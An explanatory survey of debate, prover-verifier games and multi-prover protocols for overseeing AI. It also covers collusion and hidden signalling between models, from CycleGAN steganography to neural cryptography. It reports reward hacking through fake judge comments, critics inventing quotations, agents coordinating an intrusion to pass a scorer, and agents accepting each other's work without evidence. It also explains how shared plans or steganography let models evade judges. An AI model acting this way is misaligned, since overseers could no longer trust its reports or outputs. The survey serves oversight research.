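If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal flaw, a step the judge picks at random will be sound 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong.

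The PSPACE result avoided this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a moderate amount, even against an opponent with exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining why every piece of the code works, whereas the attraction of debate was that the judge could look at one disputed line.

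### Debating probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but removes the opponent's task of finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. Alice earns points if the next round shows an error in the direction it named. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

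Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of them is certainly false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to point to an error in these numbers. Whichever subclaim it picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 0.1. If Alice does the same thing one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice no longer gains from obfuscation, because it can't use a flaw that it can't locate.

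The protocol guarantees that a dishonest Alice can't gain much on average, because with a limited amount of extra computing, Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth. It guarantees an honest Alice a positive score only if Alice can answer every subclaim that could come up and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ (rho) if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · ε of being wrong.

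Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed, so ρ = 4 no matter how many studies there are. If an argument needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ = q, because an error could be in any one of them.

The honest prover's guaranteed score is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. Bob has to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that limit, and the computing he needs grows with the limit's inverse square. For example, if an argument splits in two at each of 10 levels and needs every part to be true, then with ρ = 2 the gains have to stay below 1/2,048, which multiplies Bob's work by more than four million. The whole argument has only 1,024 steps, so it would be easier to read it all. The protocol saves work when ρ is much smaller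 than the number of subclaims per level, but the number of subclaims also has to stay small, because Bob's work grows exponentially with it.

The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice can't find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, and they argue that people should distrust arguments that depend on many uncertain steps all being right. The theorem depends on exactly how stability is defined. Their first version defined it in terms of conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem, and they published a corrected version in July 2026. The theorem also describes an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that training two language models would reach that equilibrium.

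### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

Much of the early work with language models used a reading test called QuALITY, in which the debaters had read a long story and the judge had not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in this setting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) studied tasks without a hidden text, where debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This fits the economic theory, since debaters with a hidden text can quote it to prove facts the judge lacks.

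In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained the debaters, again using a story hidden from the judge, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Their judge was specially trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, the judge in an earlier experiment had believed a lone consultant around 90 percent of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to.

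In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree, while consultancy had no critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the known answers.

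The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The last column shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, the average of its score for recognizing right solutions and its score for recognizing wrong ones.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved alone: debater / judge (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 |
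| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 |

The gains depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart. Once there was a critic, the judges in those pairs also verified claims far less often and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarize. The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain the pattern, because it was larger for the second pair of Qwen models than for the first.

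In the other three pairs, the critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. The share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues point out that the three successful pairs were also the most capable. The prompt mattered too, since the first pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, instead of 14.0. The critic was not trained to win, so these judges never faced an opponent that had learned their weaknesses.

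### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, rewards a model according to the verdicts of another model, the judge. If the judge is fixed, the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

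The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged it eight times. Alice's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the vote and was rewarded with the share of unfavourable votes. Training did not use the correct answers.

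Without Bob, Alice soon learned to cheat. It inserted fake comments from the judge, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating someone. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts continued to match the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without Bob, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, while a model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy is more useful than the higher peak, because without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training.

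These benefits depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early runs, Bob impressed the judge by writing longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect that without a similar measure, debate training will usually end with a debater exploiting the judge. A drawback of their limit is that some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

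Bob's reward also gave it no reason to be fair. Even with a version of the prompt that included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, Bob rarely did so by the end of training, because objecting earned a higher reward. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and restored Alice's accuracy almost to its level in debate with the normal judge, although Alice also used capital letters and accusations.

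An opponent can expose a debater's tricks while learning tricks of its own. Wells and colleagues, in a parallel study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, found that debate training raised accuracy in mathematics but that the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that study were too easy for the model. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several versions of each message and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic improved the proposer's accuracy, but optimizing the critic in this way added little further improvement.

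A further experiment suggests that the judge, and not only the critic, limits how well debate works. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whether by attacking or defending a solution. Bob still had to work out for itself whether a solution was correct. It learned to persuade the judge only slowly, although in a separate test it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones accurately. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic, for Bob to learn from.

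### People as judges

Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate, and a debater may find it easier to flatter those beliefs than to correct them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can overcome this. They recruited 507 people and chose ten topics that few of them would know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange about the two, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, with three turns each of at most 100 words.

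Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and decided alone. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started below chance, so it would have gained almost nine points even if everyone had guessed the second time. But a group that read debates before a discussion improved by a similar amount, from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not statistically significant on its own. The discussion afterwards did not raise accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

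Language models did less well as judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Carro and colleagues think that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from the debates and might be misled by them.

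Adding model judges didn't reliably help. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, discussion pushed judges towards the majority view whether or not it was right. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% with discussion, but the researchers had also given these judges different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

The human results are encouraging for debates between models that argue as well as they can from an assigned position, but they are weaker evidence about models in training. Claude Opus 4.5 had not practised against these readers or been rewarded for convincing them, whereas the debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had thousands of chances to learn what their judge would believe.

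## Protocols compared, and provers that might collude with each other

Experiments with debate and prover-verifier games mostly use different models, tasks and training methods, so their results are hard to compare. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day compared several designs on the same tests and added some of their own, including one with two provers on the same side. Such provers can plan together against the receiver, and an adversary could likewise side with the sender it is meant to oppose.

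### Seven protocols in one framework

Hammond and Adam-Day describe every protocol as a set of channels. A rule sets which models may write in each channel and when, and a model can read only the channels it belongs to. In debate, both provers share a channel with the receiver, which acts as judge. If the receiver questions two provers separately, each prover has its own channel with the receiver. In every protocol, the receiver's reward depends on giving the right answer, which it can't find alone but any prover could. The provers' interests differ at least partly from the receiver's.

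In the table, the receiver's decision counts as a round. The last column gives the class of problems the receiver can settle if the provers have unlimited computing power and everyone plays perfectly.

| Protocol | Provers | Receivers | Rounds | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
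| One prover, questioned (nip) | 1 | 1 | Many | PSPACE |
| Two provers, questioned separately (mnip) | 2 | 1 | Many | NEXP |
| Zero-knowledge nip | 1 | 3 | Many | PSPACE |
| Zero-knowledge mnip | 2 | 3 | Many | NEXP |

MA resembles NP, but the receiver may use randomness and make occasional errors. NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. For example, a short program might describe a network with too many points to list, and the problem is to decide whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that connected points always have different colours.

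A single prover can handle the same class of problems as debate if the receiver can question it over several rounds. The receiver picks its questions at random, so the prover can't prepare answers that hide every error. The zero-knowledge versions are meant to reveal only the answer, and they add two receivers. One tries to extract more information from the prover, and the other tries to produce the same kind of conversation without the prover's help. If the second receiver succeeds, the real conversation revealed nothing beyond the answer.

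### An adversary that chooses the problem

Training usually minimizes a receiver's average error. A receiver that always misjudges one program in 1,000 and gets the rest right has an average error of 0.1%, but its worst-case error, which is its error on the input it handles worst, is 100%. The difference matters if a dishonest programmer can find that program and submit it.

Hammond and Adam-Day use worst-case losses in their own protocols because of the problem with averages in Proposition 7. To make these losses easier to train on, Proposition 10 adds a further model, which moves after the receiver and the prover have fixed their strategies. This adversary picks one true input s and one false input x, and its loss is

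L_a = −e(s) − e(x),

where e is the receiver's error rate on an input. The receiver minimizes e(s) + e(x), and the prover minimizes e(s) − e(x). A perfect adversary always picks the two inputs with the highest error rates, so the equilibria for the receiver and the prover are the same as with worst-case losses. In the example, the adversary would keep submitting the misjudged program until the receiver learned to judge it correctly.

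Proposition 9 gives conditions under which training on the average is nearly enough. Roughly, the receiver's error must change smoothly between similar inputs, and the inputs it handles badly must not be too rare. Programs fit the smoothness condition poorly, since changing a few characters can make a correct program wrong.

### Matching two graphs

The first test was a toy problem: deciding whether two graphs, or sets of points joined by lines, are isomorphic. They are if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of small graphs and trained a receiver to tell which were isomorphic. The receiver's neural network was too shallow to judge every pair correctly on its own. The prover had a deeper network, and each message named a point in a graph.

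Hammond and Adam-Day compared four protocols, and only nip, in which the receiver questions a single prover over several rounds, improved the receiver's accuracy. In nip, the receiver can test whether two graphs are isomorphic by picking a random point in one and asking the prover for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can supply a similar point, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The receiver can't use this method in the original prover-verifier game because it can't ask questions. It can use the method in debate and mnip, but the method was harder for the networks to learn with two provers. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore attribute the result mainly to the task and don't treat it as a general ranking.

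The prover helped most when the receiver couldn't solve the problem alone but had enough capacity to learn this kind of questioning. Smaller receivers failed even with a prover.

### Finding bugs in programs

In the second test, which was closer to a practical use, the receiver had to decide whether a Python program solved a given problem. Hammond and Adam-Day took human-written solutions to programming exercises and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one solution for each exercise. The median change was seven characters, and every altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o played the provers, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the receiver.

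Training consisted of eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the models held conversations, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the ones that earned it a reward. Every protocol did modestly better than a receiver trained alone. The two questioning protocols, nip and mnip, improved accuracy the most, by around 11%.

To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted how often the receiver was wrong all ten times. By this measure, mnip did best. In the two mnip conversations that the paper prints, the receiver mostly asks the provers different questions, so the second prover may have helped simply by explaining more of the program. The result therefore doesn't show that the receiver had learned to check the provers against each other.

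Debate did worse because the judge rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that finding one flaw is easier than showing that every line is right, which gives the debater arguing for rejection an advantage. Expert iteration then made the bias worse. If a judge sees equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, accepts 20% of the correct ones and rejects 90% of the faulty ones, then 82% of its correct verdicts are rejections. The next round trains only on conversations with correct verdicts, so the judge learns to reject even more often.

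A "stabilized" version of the training replaced the receiver's verdict with the right answer in 80% of conversations at first, then gradually reduced that share to zero. Every protocol's worst-case performance improved, and debate now did particularly well. The protocols' average accuracy changed only slightly, rising for some and falling for others. But the receiver trained alone became much more accurate, so part of the original gain from questioning provers was probably due to a poorly trained baseline.

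Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that two tasks are far from representative and that they didn't test every version of debate. They also didn't use the adversary that chooses the problem, or reinforcement learning for the programming task, so the experiments don't fully test their theory.

### When an adversary changes sides

So far, collusion has meant a private convention between a sender and its receiver. An adversary could preserve such a convention by cooperating with the sender. If Morgana never exploited the sea-and-sky code, Arthur would have no reason to give it up. Measured soundness would then be as misleading as it is when Morgana is too weak to find the code.

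The simplest safeguard against collusion is to give the models opposed payoffs. In debate, one model's win is the other's loss, so no joint plan can raise both rewards. In mnip, both provers gain when the receiver accepts, so the protocol protects the receiver by keeping the provers apart.

### Questioning provers separately

The idea comes from Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. They compare the receiver to an interrogator with two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi. The suspects may plan for as long as they like, but during questioning they sit in separate rooms and can't hear each other's questions or answers.

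Suppose two provers falsely claim that someone can colour the corners of a triangle red and blue so that no two corners have the same colour. The receiver asks each prover for the colour of one randomly chosen corner. Their answers must match if they get the same corner and differ if they get different corners.

There are nine equally likely pairs of questions. The provers' best plan is to agree on a colouring with, say, two red corners and one blue. They pass on the three pairs in which both are asked about the same corner, and on the four in which one is asked about a red corner and the other about the blue one. They fail on the two pairs in which they are asked about different red corners. They therefore pass each round with probability 7/9, and their chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is below 1%.

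A single prover answering both questions would pass every time because it could adjust its second answer to fit the first, and so would two provers that could communicate. The receiver catches the lie only because neither prover is told which corner the other got.

Ben-Or and colleagues wanted proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a claim, without assuming that certain calculations are hard. They relied instead on physically separating the provers. Their example is a customer who proves their identity with two bank cards, which the bank machine prevents from communicating. They also proved that using more than two provers doesn't let the receiver settle any further problems. Later work showed that two provers are enough for every problem in NEXP.

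Separating AI agents may be harder than separating bank cards. Luo and colleagues describe an incident from July 2026 in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Without being told to, agents that should have been isolated from one another turned a package repository into a shared message board, then coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an independent investigation, the agents were trying to get the scoring system to pass them on impossible tasks.

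### Plans agreed beforehand

Ben-Or and colleagues let the provers share a list of random numbers as well as a plan, so they can vary their answers together. This doesn't help in the triangle game, because each random number only selects one of the available plans, and no plan passes more than seven times in nine.

The possibility of planning does affect how developers should test the receiver. Suppose one prover always answers "red" and the other always answers "blue". They pass whenever they get different corners, which is six times in nine. Neither can do better by changing only its own answers, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if both switch to the shared colouring, they pass seven times in nine. Developers who improved one prover at a time could get stuck at six in nine and overestimate the receiver's soundness.

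In Theorem 11, Hammond and Adam-Day use a correlated equilibrium, which lets the provers coordinate through a shared random signal. The theorem states that mnip strategies form a valid two-prover proof system exactly when they are an approximate verifier-leading correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium normally requires only that no player gains by deviating alone, which the "red" and "blue" provers already satisfy. The proof goes further and treats the two provers as one player choosing a joint strategy, so the verifier's rule has to withstand the best plan the pair could make.

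### Paying one prover to expose the other

*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) studies provers that each try to maximize their own payment, rather than acting as teammates or opponents. In its example, a client wants to know whether three colours are enough for a graph. A solver either says no or sends a colouring. If it sends one, a checker either approves it or names two connected points that have the same colour, and the client looks up only those two points.

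| What happens | Solver gets | Checker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Solver says that no colouring exists | $1 | – |
| Checker approves the colouring | $2 | $1 |
| Checker reports a real error | $0 | $2 |
| Checker reports a false error | $2 | $0 |

The checker earns more when it approves correct colourings and reports wrong ones. The solver can predict this, so it does best to send a correct colouring if there is one and to say no if there isn't. Teammates wouldn't have these incentives because they gain nothing by exposing each other, and neither would direct opponents, because they can't both earn more by agreeing on the truth.

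Lying also has to reduce the provers' payment by enough. Chen and colleagues measure this with a utility gap, where a gap of u means the protocol works even if the provers ignore losses of up to about 1/u. The size of the loss would matter for neural networks too, since training may not pick up a very small difference in reward.

The scheme fails if the provers try to maximise their combined pay. The pair earns $3 when the checker approves a wrong colouring and $2 when the checker reports the error. Training both models on the total would therefore reward them for deceiving the client.

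### Leaving no room for hidden signals

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, tried to stop cheating players from coordinating during a game. They call a protocol collusion-free if cheating players can achieve no more than they could in an ideal game, where each player sits in a sealed room and can contact only a trusted referee. The players may still agree on a strategy before the game and share information after it.

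The main obstacle is steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent one. For example, a photographer could send a portrait in which the colour of the 30th hair from the left signals 0 or 1. When messages contain enough randomness, nobody can detect such signals, yet secure protocols need randomness. Lepinski and colleagues solve this by splitting the protocol into two phases:

1. Before the game begins, the players generate all the random numbers they will need and exchange some of them in sealed envelopes. Hidden signals are useless at this stage because nobody has any cards yet.
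2. During the game, all messages are public, and each move has only one valid message. Players can't hide a signal in their choice of message, although the moves themselves can still carry one.

The method needs real envelopes or some other private physical channel, and the players must have no other way to communicate. Lepinski and colleagues mention winks, coughs and the timing of messages as signals that their protocol can't prevent. The game must also have a limited length and publicly visible moves. They prove that without private channels, no protocol works for all games. They also prove that no protocol works for all games of unlimited length or for all games with private moves.

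This method doesn't carry over to ordinary debate, because an argument in English can have many valid wordings. Even a debate about numbers can carry hidden signals. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a form of debate in which one model reports a probability for each step of a long calculation and its opponent can challenge any report. The judge checks only a challenged step and tolerates small errors, so a debater can shift its reports slightly to convey information about an unrelated secret and still win with a correct answer.

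The information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose an additional check for small errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this leakage but doesn't make the debate confidential. They measure only what the judge could learn, but the opponent sees the same reports, so debaters could also signal each other through small errors that pass the checks. Opposed payoffs don't prevent this, because they depend only on who wins.

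### Copies of one model

Developers often use copies of one model for several roles. Lepinski and colleagues show how copies can coordinate when every message is public. The cheating players agree on a list of random numbers before the game, and each then runs the same program with that list. All the copies receive the same messages and stay in the same state, so each can predict what the others will do, and together they act as a single player without hidden signals.

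This is a greater concern for debate than for separate questioning. Debaters read the same transcript, so copies could coordinate in this way if their rewards gave them a reason to. The theory of separate questioning already allows the provers to share a plan and random numbers, so two copies in the triangle game would still pass at most seven times in nine.

Copies can also serve as a safeguard. In the debate that Holland and colleagues analyse, each debater asks an independent copy of its opponent for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is random too, and neither debater can steer it. This protection fails if both copies give numbers they agreed on in advance.

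The evidence so far suggests that collusion depends more on the models' rewards than on whether they are copies. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the same model played Alice and Bob, yet Bob learned to object to almost everything Alice wrote. Luo and colleagues also studied two copies of one model, but these shared a reward that rose with every verdict that matched the quality of the work. They drifted towards accepting each other's work without the required evidence.

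In an earlier study of the same game, Shi and colleagues found that agents began to do this in 93.6% of runs across ten models. They didn't need a joint plan. Luo and colleagues examined the private notes that the agents wrote after each episode, and found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents had written a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in their next verdict 63.8% of the time after writing such a note, and 11.4% of the time after writing other notes.

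When Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that kept withholding acceptance, the untrained agent's behaviour didn't change. This suggests it was responding to feedback on its own verdicts and didn't depend on its partner's cooperation. Using two different models would leave that incentive in place.

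## Adversaries that only watch or eavesdrop

An adversary that only watches won't stop models from colluding through a private code if it is rewarded for a task unrelated to that code, even if its rewards are opposed to theirs. In a well-known image translation system, two such adversaries inspected every picture, and the other networks still hid a private code in them. An eavesdropper can even make the problem worse, because it gives the communicating models a reason to invent a code.

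### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN, which appeared in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps. It learns from a pile of each, with no information about which map belongs to which photograph. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two further networks, called discriminators, try to tell the generated images from real ones, and F and G earn reward for fooling them. F and G also have to make a round trip return the original image, so they minimize

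‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars measure the difference between two images. On the trip from photograph to map and back, F is the sender, the map is the message and G is the receiver. The hope was that F would have to draw an accurate map, because G needs one to rebuild the photograph.

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, whose rebuilt photographs were suspiciously good. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. F's map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G restored every dot. When Chu and colleagues raised the contrast of the generated maps, they found the steganography that the title refers to, a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty, which a real map lacked.

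They then tested which information in the map G used to rebuild the photograph. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which people can't see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes whole patches instead of single pixels, had little effect. G therefore relied mostly on the hidden pattern and much less on the map's visible content.

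Chu and colleagues also held G fixed and searched for maps that would make it produce a photograph of their choice. An invisible change to almost any map was enough, so anyone who could run the search could forge a message to G. The necessary change became smaller as training went on, which means that training made G easier to steer. Chu and colleagues describe this as G "cooperating" in an attack on itself.

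### Why the discriminators missed it

In the animal game, a private code and plain English score equally well. Here, a map with a hidden code scores better than one without, because the same map fits a huge number of photographs, which may differ in the colour of the roofs or the position of the trees. Suppose roofs come in four equally common colours and maps show them all in grey. Without a hidden code, G can get the colour right only one time in four, however long it trains, but it can be right every time if F adds a faint signal for the colour.

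A map has plenty of room for such signals. At 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, it contains 196,608 values. If F could either raise each value by one level or leave it alone, the pattern would hold up to 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

The discriminators penalized only maps that looked wrong, so F could avoid the penalty by keeping the signal faint. Their task did not depend on whether a map matched its photograph or held more information than a map should. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, add that the discriminator never gets a real and a generated image of the same scene. It therefore has to model the whole range of real maps very well to detect a faint signal.

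A model can reconstruct its input even when the message is incorrect. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into maps that label each pixel as road, building, car and so on. In one scene, the system labelled a car partly as a building and partly as a tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly from the map.

### Giving the adversary a different task

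Bashkirova and colleagues tried two remedies. They added random noise to every generated map before G received it, to block faint signals. They also added a second adversary, the "guess discriminator", which receives the original photograph and the rebuilt one in random order and is trained to identify the fake. Since both show the same scene, it can compare them for small differences instead of judging realism in general.

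The honesty error measures how much G depends on hidden signals. Every colour in a generated map is replaced with the nearest colour that real maps use, which wipes out faint patterns, and the error is how much worse the reconstruction becomes. A system that reads only the visible map would score about zero.

| Task and measure | Original CycleGAN | With noise | With guess discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
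| Game scenes: honesty error | 27.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Game scenes: labelling accuracy | 22.6% | 24.0% | 23.7% |
| Aerial photographs: honesty error | 21.8 | 12.3 | 7.5 |
| Aerial photographs: labelling accuracy | 23.3% | 24.2% | 24.1% |

Both remedies greatly reduced the hiding, but neither eliminated it. The system with the guess discriminator still hid road markings in its maps of game scenes. The maps improved only slightly. A network trained on matched pairs of images did much better, with an accuracy of 40.4% on game scenes and 30.1% on aerial photographs.

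It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new adversary, because Bashkirova and colleagues also cut the weight on the round-trip loss from 10 to between 1 and 2 in those runs, which weakens the incentive to hide anything. The cleanest comparison is the noise run on aerial photographs, where the weights stayed the same and the honesty error fell from 21.8 to 12.3.

The guess discriminator also has a weakness in principle. It penalizes poor reconstructions, and the models can avoid the penalty by hiding a better code. If the code were perfect, the rebuilt photograph would be identical to the original, and the discriminator could do no better than chance at telling them apart.

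Chu and colleagues instead suggested removing the reason to hide information. If each map had a fourth, openly available channel besides its three colours, F could put the roof colours and tree positions there. That may not be enough either, because Bashkirova and colleagues still found signs of a hidden signal when CycleGAN translated images of one computer-generated actor into another in the same pose, a task in which a translation without a hidden signal need not lose any information.

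### An eavesdropper that has to stay ignorant

In CycleGAN, the round-trip loss encouraged a code, and the discriminators failed to stop it. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016), the code develops because of the adversary. The paper uses three networks. Alice receives a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key, and sends 16 numbers. Bob receives the numbers and the key and has to recover the message. Eve, the eavesdropper, receives only the numbers and also tries to recover the message.

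Eve minimizes L_Eve, the average number of bits it gets wrong. With N bits in the message and L_Bob for Bob's errors, Alice and Bob minimize

L_Bob + ((N/2 − L_Eve) / (N/2))².

The second term is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong, as expected from guessing. With 16 bits, it is 0.25 if Eve gets four wrong and 1 if Eve gets none wrong. It is also 1 if Eve gets all 16 wrong, because Eve could then recover the message by flipping every bit.

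This loss rewards the pair for using a code the eavesdropper can't read. In the animal game, suppose the sender and receiver share a secret number, 0, 1 or 2, which changes at random for every picture. The sender starts with A for cat, B for dog or C for bird, then moves forward by the secret number of letters, returning to A after C. The receiver reverses the shift and is always right. Each animal gets each letter a third of the time, so an eavesdropper who doesn't know the number can't learn anything about the animal from the letter. Plain English would work just as well for the receiver, but the eavesdropper would understand it too, so the pair's loss would be higher.

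Alice and Bob learned to encrypt without being taught how. In one successful run, Eve was gradually learning to read their early messages. Alice and Bob changed their method after about 10,000 training steps, and by 15,000 steps Eve's accuracy was close to that of random guessing. Their method mixed the key into the message, so that flipping a single bit of the key noticeably changed three to six of the 16 numbers in the encrypted message.

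But the encryption was unreliable. Six of 20 runs failed because Bob made too many mistakes or Eve made too few. For the other 14, Abadi and Andersen froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch. During training, Eve had been getting more than 7.3 of the 16 bits wrong. The best new Eve for each pair got between 4.67 and 6.97 wrong. On average it got 6.1 wrong, so it read about 62% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% from guessing. The Eves from training had therefore made the encryption look more secure than it was, a problem that also occurs with receivers in prover-verifier games. Only ten of the 20 runs met Abadi and Andersen's standard for success of at most 0.05 wrong bits for Bob and at least six for the best Eve.

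In a harder version, Alice had only a public key, which Eve could also see, and only Bob had the secret key. Most of these runs failed against a new Eve. In one run the code withstood five new Eves, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could read the messages again.

An eavesdropper is useful when secrecy is the goal. In another experiment, Alice received three related values and had to publish an estimate of a fourth without revealing the third. By the end of training, Eve could guess the third value no better than a network that had seen none of Alice's output. But rewarding Alice and Bob when Eve fails pushes them away from grounded messages, which anyone can use. Rewarding them when Eve understands would remove the push towards secrecy without guaranteeing grounded messages, because an Eve that trains on their messages could learn any fixed private code along with Bob.

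### Describing a picture to one listener but not another

In *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022) studied whether a speaker and a listener can keep a secret in the kind of game that usually produces emergent codes. The speaker has to describe something so that the listener can identify it but an adversary can't. The pairs managed this when they had more training time or shared some knowledge that the adversary lacked, much as Abadi and Andersen's networks shared a key.

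The adversary also led the speakers to use fewer messages, each with more meanings. This fits the example with the shifted letters, where "A" can stand for any of the three animals and only someone with the secret number knows which. Messages with several meanings are harder for everyone else to read, including people who want to check the language.

Language models can produce such descriptions without any training for the game. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) asked models that handle both text and images to describe one of ten pictures so that a partner could pick it out but an overseer could not. The table shows how often the partner and the overseer found the right picture when GPT-4o played all three roles. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

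| Pictures | Partner who had the code | Partner without the code | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
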